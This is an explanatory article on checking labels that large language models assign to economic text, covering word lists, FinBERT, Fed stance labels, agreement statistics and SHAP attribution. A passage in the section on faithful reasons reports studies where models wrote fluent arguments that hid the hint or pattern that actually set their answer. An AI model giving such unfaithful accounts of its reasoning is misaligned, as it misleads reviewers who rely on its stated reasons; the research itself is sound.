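# Verifying Economic Text Classification by Large Language Models That Cannot Be Explained

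## Classifying economic text and verifying the labels

Economic classification means assigning a text or a record to an economically meaningful category, called its label. A headline may be good or bad news for a company. A central bank's statement may be hawkish, leaning towards higher interest rates, or dovish, leaning towards lower ones. A loan application may come from a borrower who is likely to default. A single label rarely matters much, because economists combine thousands of them into an index, put the index into a regression, and draw conclusions about share prices, inflation or credit. For a long time, people did the labelling by hand or with computer programs that counted words. Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict words, now do a growing share of it.

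Central banks are keen users of text classification. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes a sentiment index for financial news that the National Bank of Romania built with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a tool that staff at Germany's Bundesbank use to sort documents into categories. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) classifies central banks' own publications. *From Text to Quantified Insights*, by Silva, Moriya and Veyrune (2025), presents a model that labels each sentence by topic, policy stance, sentiment and audience. The IMF's collection for such work (2026) holds over 25 million sentences from 171 central banks. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found that financial firms increasingly use AI for algorithmic trading, investment research and sentiment analysis. Sentiment analysis usually means labelling text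 as positive, neutral or negative.

*Large language models* (2024), a primer for economists from the Bank for International Settlements, includes an example that shows how much conclusions can depend on the labels. The bank's economists cut 63,388 news articles from 2021 to 2023 into passages of about 100 words and kept the 38,751 passages about market sentiment, fundamentals such as profits and employment, or monetary policy. A model then labelled each passage negative, neutral or positive for share prices, scored as −1, 0 or 1, and the economists summed the scores for each topic. The correlation with stock returns was 0.64 for market sentiment and 0.52 for fundamentals, but only 0.30 for monetary policy. The economists suggest that strong fundamentals may have offset the effect of rising interest rates. The model may instead just be worse at labelling passages about monetary policy. The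 correlations are consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires checking the labels.

### Three ways to label a text

The simplest method is a word list. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) lists 2,337 words that are usually negative in a financial sense and 353 that are usually positive, drawn from the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. A text's negative score is the share of its words on the negative list. A positive word does not count as positive if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" is among the three words before it.

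The invented sentence "The unit was not profitable, and litigation claims added to its loss" has twelve words. "Litigation", "claims" and "loss" are on the negative list. "Profitable" is on the positive list, but it is not counted as positive because "not" stands directly before it. The negative share is three words in twelve, or 25%, compared with an average of 1.39% in the annual reports. Anyone can repeat the calculation by hand. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) provides the whole list for download and records the year in which each word entered or left a category.

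However, word counts ignore word order. *Large Language Models in Economics* (Ash, Hansen and Muvdi, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that calls economic growth weak and productivity trends strong. Swapping the two adjectives reverses the meaning but doesn't change any of the word counts.

A fine-tuned model can tell such sentences apart. Developers start with a language model that has learned general patterns of language by predicting missing words. They replace its last layer, which predicted the missing word, with one that produces a probability for each category. Then they run the model on texts that people have labelled, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the human labels more probable. The best-known examples in finance are called FinBERT. Ash and colleagues report that one version was first trained on 4.9 billion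 words and word fragments from company filings, earnings calls and analysts' reports.

A prompted large language model can classify text without the user training it or changing its parameters. The user writes an instruction in plain English, such as "answer with positive, neutral or negative", adds the text and perhaps a few solved examples, and takes the reply as the label. Changing one sentence in the prompt is enough to switch from sentiment to policy stance, which explains much of the method's appeal. This sensitivity to wording is also a weakness, because small changes that the user thinks are harmless can also alter the labels. Ash and colleagues mention adding an "other" category and asking for an explanation as two such changes.

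### Why a prompted model is a black box

A model is a black box if anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can follow how it turns one into the other. Large language models are black boxes largely because of their size. They can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a word or rule that a reader could look up. Fine-tuned models have the same problem on a smaller scale, but their users at least know which labelled examples were used to tune them.

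The training data of the large models are mostly secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data were among the topics on which the companies disclosed least. Many developers also withhold the parameters, or weights, so an outsider can only send text in and get text back. *LEX-EC* (2026), a study of models that infer personality from a person's writing, points out that providers often revise closed models and may withdraw the older versions, after which nobody can rerun the original test.

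Some of this depends on the provider rather than on prompting. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, favour models with downloadable weights partly because a researcher can document the exact version and prompt. This solves the problem of changing versions, but it does not make the parameters readable or necessarily reveal the training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 in the transparency index.

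A checker who cannot explain a model's labels loses the ability to trace errors to their cause, as researchers could with a faulty word list. Before 2011, finance researchers commonly used a Harvard list of negative words made for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald examined which of its words accounted for the negative counts in 50,115 annual reports. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, "mine" alone made up over a quarter of the count. It was then easy to predict that the list would make other mining companies look negative for no reason, and drug makers too, because it also included "cancer". Random noise weakens the relationships that a regression estimates, but errors concentrated in one industry are worse because they can create a relationship that does not exist. Once the researchers had found the misleading words, they could remove them from the list.

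If a prompted model makes the same mistake with a mining company, the checker has no entry to look up and cannot tell whether the training data, the wording of the prompt or chance caused it. The checker also learns little about the next error from this one. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times to rate one restaurant review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, on both sides of the midpoint. They also asked another model, Mixtral 8x22B, to score and label reviews in separate prompts, and it gave fairly high scores to some reviews that it labelled negative. The first result concerns a single review, and users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but the sensitivity to wording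 would remain.

Labeling text with a language model raises a further doubt that counting words does not. Suppose a researcher asks a model today to label a 2021 headline about a company that collapsed in 2023. The model may label it negative because of the words in the headline or because its training data included articles about the collapse. The label would be the same either way, and the records that could show which happened are not public. The records that could reveal training leakage, the overlap between a model's training data and the data used to test it, are not public either. Wan and colleagues found no company that disclosed this overlap adequately.

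### Plausible and faithful explanations

One obvious way to verify a label is to ask for the reasons behind it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced after the output, either by a separate method or by the model itself. When a language model explains its own output in words, the account is called a self-explanation. An explanation is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. It can have either property without the other.

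A model's explanation can be plausible but unfaithful to how it chose the label, which is dangerous because careful reading won't expose the problem. Suppose a model labels the headline "Retailer posts record revenue but warns of weak holiday sales" as negative, and explains that the warning about future sales outweighs revenue already earned. Any analyst would find this reasonable. But changing only the retailer's name turns the label positive. The warning appears in both versions, so it cannot have decided the label. The name did, perhaps because the training data contained many stories about the first retailer's troubles.

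An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. "This report is negative because it contains the word 'mine'" faithfully describes how the Harvard list works, but nobody would find it convincing. That combination was useful because it led the researchers to the fault.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) states that a prompted model's stated reasons are not inherently faithful to its internal reasoning. It prefers fine-tuned classifiers in regulated settings because established methods can estimate how much each word contributed to their output. Chatbot training gives some grounds for this concern. Ash and colleagues explain that part of the training rewards answers that human raters prefer. A rater can judge whether a reason sounds right but cannot see whether it is the true one. This matters for a lender legally required to tell applicants why they were rejected.

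### Sentiment has no instrument reading

Nobody can measure sentiment directly, as a thermometer measures temperature, so Bisharat and Hean check whether the labels agree with human readers and whether they are associated with what happened afterwards.

A human benchmark is a set of labels assigned by people, against which a researcher compares a model's labels. Its first difficulty is that the question put to those people may be ambiguous. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, shows that researchers have used "sentiment" to mean emotion, opinion, the expected direction of a market, or a vague sense of good or bad. A headline such as "Bank cuts 4,000 jobs to restore profits" (again invented) is negative in the first sense and possibly positive in the third. Burnham had three models label tweets about politicians, with separate prompts for emotional tone,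 opinion and plain "sentiment". The sentiment labels mostly followed emotional tone. A researcher who used them to measure opinion could expect them to be right at most about two-thirds of the time. The models date from 2024, but a better model would still have to infer which meaning the researcher intended, because the word itself is ambiguous.

Checking labels against later outcomes avoids that difficulty but creates others. Bisharat and Hean ran twelve classifiers on 221 quarterly earnings announcements by 15 large American companies. Several produced scores that correlated with earnings surprises, the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts. None produced scores with a statistically significant link to the next day's share price. This does not show that the labels were wrong, because prices move for many reasons that are not in a press release. Even in the 50,115 annual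 reports, the share of words on Loughran and McDonald's negative list had a correlation of only −0.021 with returns around the filing date, against −0.004 for the Harvard list. With enough texts, outcomes can help to rank two methods, but a checker cannot use them to determine whether the label on a particular text is right.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa

Most verification therefore relies on counting how often the model agrees with people. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the human one. It can make a model look better than it is when one category dominates. Suppose that people have marked 100 of 1,000 headlines as negative, and that a model marks 80 as negative, 60 of them correctly. The model has wrongly marked 20 headlines as negative and missed 40 negative ones, so its accuracy is 94%, but a model that never answered "negative" would still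 reach 90%.

Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of the model's negative labels that are correct, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of truly negative headlines that the model labels negative, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The model that never answers "negative" has a recall of zero. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high.

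Bisharat and Hean report these measures, as percentages, for all three kinds of classifier on 2,264 financial news sentences that the human readers all labeled the same way.

| Classifier | Kind | Accuracy | F1, positive | F1, negative | F1, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald | Word list | 64.3 | 45.9 | 32.1 | 75.8 |
| FinBERT-Tone | Fine-tuned | 91.7 | 83.8 | 90.6 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Prompted | 92.1 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 94.4 |

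About 61% of the sentences were neutral, so the word list, which anyone can check by hand, was only about three points more accurate on this test than a rule that called everything neutral. The small prompted model, whose workings nobody can follow, did as well as the specialist one. (Some other fine-tuned models scored above 99%, but they had trained on the same set of sentences.) The Harvard list was also open to inspection but inaccurate. Loughran and McDonald found that 73.8% of its negative counts came from words, such as "tax" and "board", that are not usually negative in finance. They chose to test that list because it was public, so they could see which words made up the total. Keyword rules also tend to miss relevant texts. In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), a study of news about policy uncertainty, they had a recall of 45%, compared with 82% for the best language model.

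Unanimous sentences are also easier to classify. *Can News Predict the Market?* (Karaoglu and Gowda, 2026) cites results for FinBERT of 97% on the unanimous sentences and 86% on the full set, which includes sentences the readers disagreed on. A checker needs to know how well the readers agreed with one another before attributing the drop to the model. Raw agreement overstates this, because two people who both answer "neutral" most of the time will often agree by chance.

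Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck. It takes the agreement above what chance would give and divides it by the most that such agreement could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers agree on 84% of texts, and each labels 80% of them "neutral", 10% "positive" and 10% "negative". If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "neutral" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of texts, on "positive" for 1% and on "negative" for 1%, which makes chance agreement 66%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

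Kappa depends on the mix of categories. If the two readers had used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 33%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Kappas from different collections of text are therefore hard to compare. Within one collection, the kappa between two readers gives a sense of what a model could reasonably achieve. A model that matched one of these readers on 84% of texts, with the same mix of labels, would agree with that reader as well as the other reader does.

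## Federal Reserve statements and the reasons GPT models give

Central bank statements are a hard case for any human benchmark because experts can reasonably disagree about what they mean. About every six weeks, the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) set the Federal Reserve's target for short-term interest rates. The committee publishes a statement and, later, minutes, but it withholds the full transcript for five years, so investors study every sentence of the statement for hints about the next decision. The committee's careful, technical language is known as Fedspeak.

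*Hawkish* and *dovish* originally described people. *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence* (2025) follows the usual definition, in which hawkish policymakers give more weight to stable prices and dovish ones to employment and output. When the words describe a sentence, they usually refer to the direction of interest rates instead. If a policymaker who worries mostly about unemployment says that inflation is too high and rates must rise, the sentence is still hawkish.

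Stance also differs from sentiment. "Inflation has risen sharply" and "Unemployment has risen sharply" are both bad news, but the first is a reason to raise interest rates and the second is a reason to cut them. Even a perfect sentiment classifier would give both sentences the same label.

### Why one sentence can be hard to place

Many sentences have no clear stance on their own. Kanganis and Keith (2025), in *Op-Fed*, labelled 1,044 sentences from FOMC transcripts and recorded how much of the surrounding discussion a reader needed to understand each one. One member said, "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal." A reader has to go back ten turns to learn that the proposal was a quarter-point increase in interest rates. In a pilot round, 65% of the relevant sentences needed such context, though that figure is rough because only 27 of the 200 pilot sentences expressed an opinion about monetary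 policy. Published statements are tidier than conversation, but they also contain pronouns and comparisons that refer to earlier sentences.

Another difficulty is deciding how much to infer from a sentence. "In addition, U.S. inflation remains muted" does not mention interest rates. Readers who infer that low inflation leaves room for rate cuts will call it dovish, while those who consider only what it states will call it neutral. Jones (2025), in the Reserve Bank of Australia working paper *Ornithologist*, identifies this choice as a source of disagreement between expert annotators.

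The sentence about muted inflation comes from the best-known collection of labelled Fed text, which Shah, Paturi and Chava (2023) describe in *Trillion Dollar Words*. They gathered speeches, press conference transcripts and minutes from 1996 to 2022, labelled a sample of the sentences as hawkish, dovish or neutral, and tested several kinds of classifier on them. They labelled the inflation sentence dovish. Kanganis and Keith object to the large gap between what the sentence states and what the label implies. They also point out that Shah and colleagues used keywords such as "inflation" to choose sentences, so the collection underrepresents remarks about policy that avoid the usual terms.

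Researchers still test new models on these labels. *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) tests two inexpensive models that return a probability for each permitted label and no explanation. On 1,000 of the Fed sentences, TypeSafe's Jev was right 73% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66%. On 1,000 sentences of financial news that people had labelled for sentiment, Jev was right 92% of the time and Luna 96%.

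Some of that gap may come from the human labels. One sentence in *fomc-communication*, a public file of Fed sentences with stance labels, links inflation targeting with more communication and transparency by central banks. It is labeled hawkish. A model that answered "neutral" would be marked wrong, although many economists would probably agree with that answer. To justify "hawkish", a model would have to supply an argument that the sentence does not contain.

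### What Hansen and Kazinnik found

The best-known early test of GPT models on Fedspeak is *Can ChatGPT Decipher Fedspeak?* (2023), by Hansen and Kazinnik, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They compared the models' labels for sentences from FOMC announcements with labels from human readers, and did the same for methods economists commonly used at the time, including word lists and BERT, an older language model from Google. The GPT models came closest to the human labels. They did so without any labelled examples, and fine-tuning improved them further, according to *ChatGPT Can Decode Fed Speak, Predict Stock Moves From Headlines* (2023), a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives.

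The result attracted a lot of attention. Tett (2023), in *Letting AI loose on finance opens a Pandora's box*, wrote that robots might now decode the Fed chair's mind better than other available systems. Other researchers got less favourable results with models of the same period. Kanganis and Keith cite a 2023 study by Peskoff and colleagues that estimated an F1 of only 0.57 for GPT-3 and GPT-4 on hawkish and dovish labels, using a small human-labelled sample. Jones cites a 2024 study by Gambacorta and colleagues in which BERT-type models, fine-tuned on central bank text, reached about 84% accuracy and beat the generative models. The three studies used different sentences and different human readers, so their figures cannot be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that GPT's lead depended on which models it was compared with, and in particular on whether the older models had been trained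 on central bank text.

Hansen and Kazinnik also asked for explanations of the labels, and their 2024 revision describes GPT-4's as "on par with human reasoning". The comparison was with an analyst whom the paper calls Bryson, a 24-year-old "known for his intelligence and curiosity", who labelled the sentences and explained his labels.

One of the sentences, from the May 2013 statement, reports that the labour market has improved somewhat in recent months, "but the unemployment rate remains elevated". The first half is mildly hawkish, because a recovering labour market needs less support from low interest rates. The second half is dovish, because high unemployment is a reason to keep that support. A method that counts words would find both hawkish and dovish signals. A human reader is likely to notice the "but" between the two halves, which in English usually gives more weight to what follows.

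GPT labelled the sentence dovish and explained that it suggests the economy has not yet fully recovered. Bryson came to a similar conclusion. An economist would accept GPT's explanation from a junior colleague, because it identifies the half of the sentence that matters and connects it to policy.

The model's explanation is much weaker evidence about how it chose the label. GPT may have weighed the two halves of the statement as Bryson did. It may instead have learned from years of financial commentary that the phrase about elevated unemployment goes with the word "dovish", and ignored the rest. Or it may have recognised the statement from its training data and reproduced what analysts wrote about it at the time. All three processes would produce the same label, and the model could give the same explanation afterwards.

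An experiment on other texts shows that a match with human reasons can prove little. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024), GPT-4 and a language-processing researcher separately explained labels that two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, had assigned to film reviews and voice-assistant-style requests. Their explanations had rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 could stand in for a human expert, which seems fair. But GPT-4 had not chosen the labels and could not see inside the models that had. It produced human-like reasons because it could see the text and the label, from which a person would have written something similar.

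The same could be true when GPT-4 explains its own label. If someone told it that the May 2013 sentence was hawkish and asked why, it could cite the improvement in the labour market, which would also be plausible.

### Testing whether a reason is faithful

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends only on what came before. If the prompt asks for a label and then a reason, the written reason cannot have caused the label, because the model wrote the label first. The reason may still describe the cause correctly. If the prompt asks for the reason first, the label may depend on it. A researcher can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the label changes. If the label stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably did not produce it.

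Changing the input is a more general test because it works for both orders. GPT's reason for the May 2013 label implies how it would label sentences that the Fed never wrote. The edits below are invented, but anyone with access to a model could test them.

| Change | Label to expect if the stated reason is faithful |
|---|---|
| "remains elevated" becomes "has returned to normal" | No longer dovish |
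| "remains elevated" becomes "is still too high" | Dovish |
| The words about improvement disappear | Dovish, perhaps more clearly |
| The prompt dates the sentence to 2006 | Dovish |
| The prompt mentions a colleague who finds the sentence hawkish | Dovish |

The last two changes test for influences that the explanation leaves out. If a new date turned the label hawkish, something about the date must have mattered, and an explanation based only on an incomplete recovery would be partial at best. A researcher would need to run each version many times, because the labels can vary by chance, and would need hundreds of sentences to learn anything about the model in general. Passing every test would show that the stated reason affects the label, but it would not rule out other influences that nobody thought to vary. Comparing the reasons with attribution scores, or with features inside the model,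 can help reveal some of them.

Experiments on language models have tested hidden influences of this kind. In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into prompts for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In most cases where a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought did not mention the hint. Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, and neither used central bank text. But they show that a model can write a fluent, relevant argument for an answer that something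 else determined, and a comparison with Bryson does not rule this out.

Researchers can also use tasks where they already know the correct rule. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), models had to infer a rule from examples, sort texts by it, and then describe it, either in their own words or by choosing from a list. The researchers also gave the models unusual inputs to check that they were following that rule and not a similar one. On the three rules that each model handled best, GPT-3 and GPT-4 both followed the rule about 90% of the time or more. GPT-4 also picked the right description from the list every time, while GPT-3 did no better than chance.

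GPT-3 could therefore apply a rule that it could not identify, so classifying correctly and explaining the classification are separate abilities. GPT-4's perfect score is encouraging, and newer models may well do better on harder versions of the task. But the study's rules were simple enough for a researcher to state. Nobody can write down the correct rule for deciding whether a Fed sentence is dovish, which is why economists use a language model, so nobody can check whether a model's account of its own rule is right.

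*ALMANACS* (2023) tests whether explanations help people predict what a model will do next. A faithful account of how a model labels Fed sentences should make its next label easier to predict. Ten people spent 40 hours each predicting models' answers, sometimes with an explanation of earlier answers and sometimes without. Overall, no type of explanation clearly improved their predictions, though the models' own written reasons did help in one area, hiring decisions. The study covers old models and a modest number of predictions, so it cannot rule out small benefits. An economist could copy the design with little effort by reading a model's reasons for 50 Fed sentences and then predicting its labels for the next 50.

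### Reasons as an aid to the reviewer

A plausible reason can still help a reviewer, who may not need to know what caused a label to judge whether it is right. If the reason includes an interpretation of the sentence, and that interpretation is wrong, the reviewer has found a problem that the label alone would have hidden.

For Marketplace's *Can ChatGPT decode what the Federal Reserve is saying?* (2023), journalists asked ChatGPT to put passages from a Fed press conference into plain language, and asked Francesco D'Acunto, a finance professor at Georgetown University, to judge the results. ChatGPT explained "cumulative tightening of monetary policy" as measures the Fed had taken "to slow down the economy and control inflation". D'Acunto objected that the Fed wanted only to control inflation, which could fall without a slowdown. ChatGPT also paraphrased a "softening of labor market conditions"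 as fewer job opportunities, but D'Acunto pointed out that firms could keep hiring while wages grew more slowly.

These were paraphrases, not labels, but the same misreadings could easily affect a label. A model that misreads the Fed as trying to slow the economy may label the Fed's statements as more hawkish than they are. D'Acunto found the added assumption in seconds because it was written in the paraphrase. The examples also show that a reason can expose a disagreement between experts. Marketplace noted that David Rubenstein, a co-founder of the investment firm Carlyle, believed the Fed wanted unemployment to rise and could not say so. On that view, ChatGPT's reading was fairly accurate.

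This kind of review catches only misreadings that appear in the explanation, not hidden influences such as the date of the statement. A convincing explanation may also persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong label. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) sets out to study whether people keep trusting GPT's explanations of news labels when the labels are wrong. In its data, GPT-4o agreed with the reference label for 62% of full articles and only 42% of short extracts. At those rates, a reviewer who approved every label with a sensible-sounding reason could let many errors through. Reviewers can guard against this by labelling the text before reading the model's reason.

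Jones tries to make the reasons themselves easier to trust. Jones considers simply prompting a language model "too magical to be trustworthy", so Ornithologist has the model follow decision trees that Jones wrote in advance, one for each of 66 topics. For a paragraph about prices, the model might have to choose whether policymakers describe inflation as a risk, seem willing to tolerate it, or do not mention it. The software allows only the listed answers. Each answer leads to another question or, at the end of a branch, to an assessment that Jones wrote.

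A reviewer can check these answers one at a time and find the first wrong one, much as Loughran and McDonald could with a faulty word list. The reviewer can also change a question without retraining anything. How the model arrived at each answer remains hidden, but it is easier to check whether a paragraph describes inflation as a risk than whether it is hawkish.

The extra transparency did not bring high accuracy. Jones labelled 100 randomly chosen paragraphs from the Australian central bank's minutes by hand. With three labels, the better of two small models agreed with Jones on 65% of the paragraphs, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 38%. The model also tended to rate the text as slightly more hawkish than Jones did. Jones followed the same decision trees when labelling, so the test measures how well the model applies Jones's scheme. It would not reveal a mistake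 in the scheme itself.

### Checking stance labels against human readers

Most later studies of Fed text check the model's labels rather than its reasons. Economists and market specialists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did this on a fairly large scale in *Fed Transparency and Policy Expectation Errors* (Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues, 2023). Analysts from the bank's markets group labelled a random sample of sentences from speeches, interviews, statements, minutes and transcripts. Three analysts read each sentence and the majority decided its label, which produced about 2,350 labelled sentences.

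The researchers used some of these to fine-tune a version of FinBERT and kept the rest for testing. The model classified 78% of the test sentences correctly, up from 73% before fine-tuning. Loughran and McDonald's word list reached 64%, and a word list that the researchers had built for central banks reached 75%. A method that anyone can check by hand therefore came within three points of the best model.

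The analysts labelled sentiment and topic, so these numbers do not measure how well a model recognises a hawkish sentence. The researchers also dropped every sentence that had no majority label among the three analysts, which probably raised the accuracy figures.

Kanganis and Keith did check stance, in stages. Their annotators decided first whether a sentence expressed an opinion, then whether it was about monetary policy, and finally whether it supported the claim "We should tighten monetary policy". Without any training examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested, was right on 80% of the opinion labels and 61% of the stance labels. The human baseline for stance was 89%. Models have improved since 2025, so the gap may have narrowed. The stages are still useful because they show which part of the task goes wrong without relying on the model's own explanation.

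Fewer than 8% of the transcript sentences took a side on monetary policy, so a random sample of 1,000 would have contained about 80 at most. To get more of them, Kanganis and Keith used a small model to find sentences worth labelling, which roughly doubled the share with an opinion or a stance. Their collection therefore no longer has the same mix of sentences as the transcripts, and an accuracy figure from it doesn't carry over directly to them.

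*Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, October 2026) shows how such choices affect the numbers. It examines whether financial markets react when American politicians publicly pressure the Fed, so its labels describe what politicians want from the Fed, not what the Fed says. The study used 11,696 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025. Three models with downloadable weights, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, grouped the articles into 7,707 events, picked out 923 in which a politician commented on the Fed, and labelled each as dovish pressure, hawkish pressure or not relevant. A label counted if at least two models agreed. This left 579 dovish and 87 hawkish events.

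The main finding depends on these labels. Each dovish event was associated with a fall of 0.91 basis points, or about a hundredth of a percentage point, in the interest rate that markets expected for the current month. Hawkish pressure had no detectable effect.

To check the labels, the researchers gave 250 events to three research assistants studying for master's degrees in economics. The assistants worked separately and could not see the models' labels or one another's. The prompt had asked each model to write up to 100 words of analysis before its label, and the researchers hid this too, so a persuasive explanation could not influence the assistants. On ten events, all three assistants chose different labels. The researchers excluded these, leaving 240 events for the main comparison.

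| Majority of human readers | Models: dovish | Models: hawkish | Models: not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 77 | 1 | 2 |
| Hawkish | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Not relevant | 20 | 25 | 65 |

The models and the human majority agreed on 189 of the 240 events, or 78.8%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. They almost never disagreed about direction. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, in which the models found pressure and the human readers did not.

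The three human readers agreed with one another less than the models did. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.49 for the readers and 0.74 for the models. Baretti and colleagues rightly do not take this as proof that the models are more reliable, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Individual readers agreed with one another on 67% to 68% of events, and individual models agreed with individual readers on 63% to 75%. On this evidence, replacing one of the readers with a model would have made little difference to the level of agreement. However, the readers and the models worked from the same instructions, which included treating criticism of the Fed during high inflation as hawkish if the politician gave no direction. If that rule is wrong, readers and models will make the same error, and it will appear in the table as agreement.

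The researchers chose the 250 events by the models' labels, taking 100 dovish, 75 hawkish and 75 not relevant. This was sensible, since a random sample would have contained only a few hawkish events, but it overrepresents hawkish labels, which make up 30% of the 240 events in the table and less than a tenth of the 923. Hawkish labels are also the least reliable. Human readers confirmed only 47 of 73 (64%), compared with 79% of the dovish labels and 93% of the "not relevant" ones. The extra hawkish events therefore lower the overall accuracy, which rose from 78.8% to 81% when Baretti and colleagues weighted the three groups by their true sizes.

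Recall, by contrast, is probably lower across all 923 events than in the table, where the models found 47 of the 50 events that people called hawkish (94%). The sample includes most of the events that the models labelled hawkish but a much smaller share of those they labelled not relevant, which is the group that contains the missed events. The models labelled up to 257 of the 923 events not relevant. If 3 in every 70 of these were hawkish, as in the sample, the models missed about 11 hawkish events and found about 56, so recall would be about 84%.

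Even that figure covers only the events that reached the last stage. The models had already discarded more than 6,700 events as not being comments by politicians on the Fed, and the sample included none of these. Baretti and colleagues argue that checking the final label also catches errors from earlier stages. It does catch irrelevant events that slipped through, but it cannot catch genuine pressure that the models discarded, because the assistants never saw those events. Checking a few hundred discarded events, drawn at random, would have given an estimate of how much genuine pressure was missing.

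Baretti and colleagues expect the false alarms to add noise and so make the estimated economic effects too small. If so, the missing effect of hawkish pressure is hard to interpret, because there were only 87 hawkish labels and over a third of them seem to be wrong. Markets may ignore hawkish pressure, or the labels may be too few and too inaccurate to show a reaction.

The models' errors in identifying dovish pressure might bias the results. The researchers instructed the models to use economic conditions to work out the direction of vague criticism, and to count criticism during a recession as dovish. False alarms could therefore cluster in bad times, when markets expect rate cuts anyway, which would make the effect look larger than it is. The researchers reduce this risk by controlling for inflation, unemployment and other economic conditions. They also reran the analysis with randomly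 chosen events that the models had labelled not relevant, and found an average effect of about a tenth of a basis point. Neither check tests the false alarms directly. A simple first step would be to look up the dates of the 20 events that the models called dovish and the human readers did not.

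## Attribution scores for a financial sentence and a loan application

A researcher who doubts a model's stated reasons can test which parts of the input affected its label without looking inside the model. The researcher changes part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for every word in a sentence, or every field in a loan application, gives each part an attribution score, which measures how much it contributed to the output. These methods work on both closed and open models if the model returns a probability or another number to compare.

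### Removing one word at a time

The invented headline "Operating loss narrowed" is good news because the company is losing less money than before, but neither "loss" nor "narrowed" is good news alone. A researcher could delete one or both of these words, always keeping "Operating", and ask a model each time for the probability that the text is positive. The probabilities used here are also invented.

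| Words kept besides "Operating" | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| "loss" | 0.10 |
| "narrowed" | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The simplest method deletes one word at a time from the full headline. Without "loss", the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.35, so "loss" scores 0.45. Without "narrowed", it falls to 0.10, so "narrowed" scores 0.70. The two words together raised the probability by only 0.50, but their scores add up to 1.15 because each word gets full credit for an effect that needs both.

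Adding the words instead of deleting them gives different scores. When neither word is present, adding "loss" lowers the probability by 0.20 and adding "narrowed" raises it by 0.05. The effect of "loss" is therefore strongly positive when "narrowed" is present and clearly negative when it is absent.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could arrive. A feature here is a word or a field. The method borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a group's gains among its members:

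score of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S is any set of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i is added to S.

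With two words, each of them comes first in half of the orders, so every weight is ½:

- "loss": ½ × (0.10 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.125
- "narrowed": ½ × (0.35 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.375

These scores add up to 0.50, the difference between the model's output for the full headline and its output for the version with neither word. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of giving each feature one score has this property and also meets two other conditions. An absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

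The scores are not easy to interpret, even though the proof guarantees consistent accounting. "Loss" has a positive score although on its own it lowers the probability. If the words had only their separate effects, −0.20 for "loss" and 0.05 for the other word, the probability for the full headline would be 0.15. It is 0.80, so the remaining 0.65 comes from the combination. SHAP adds half of this, 0.325, to each word's separate effect, giving "loss" a score of 0.125 and the other word 0.375.

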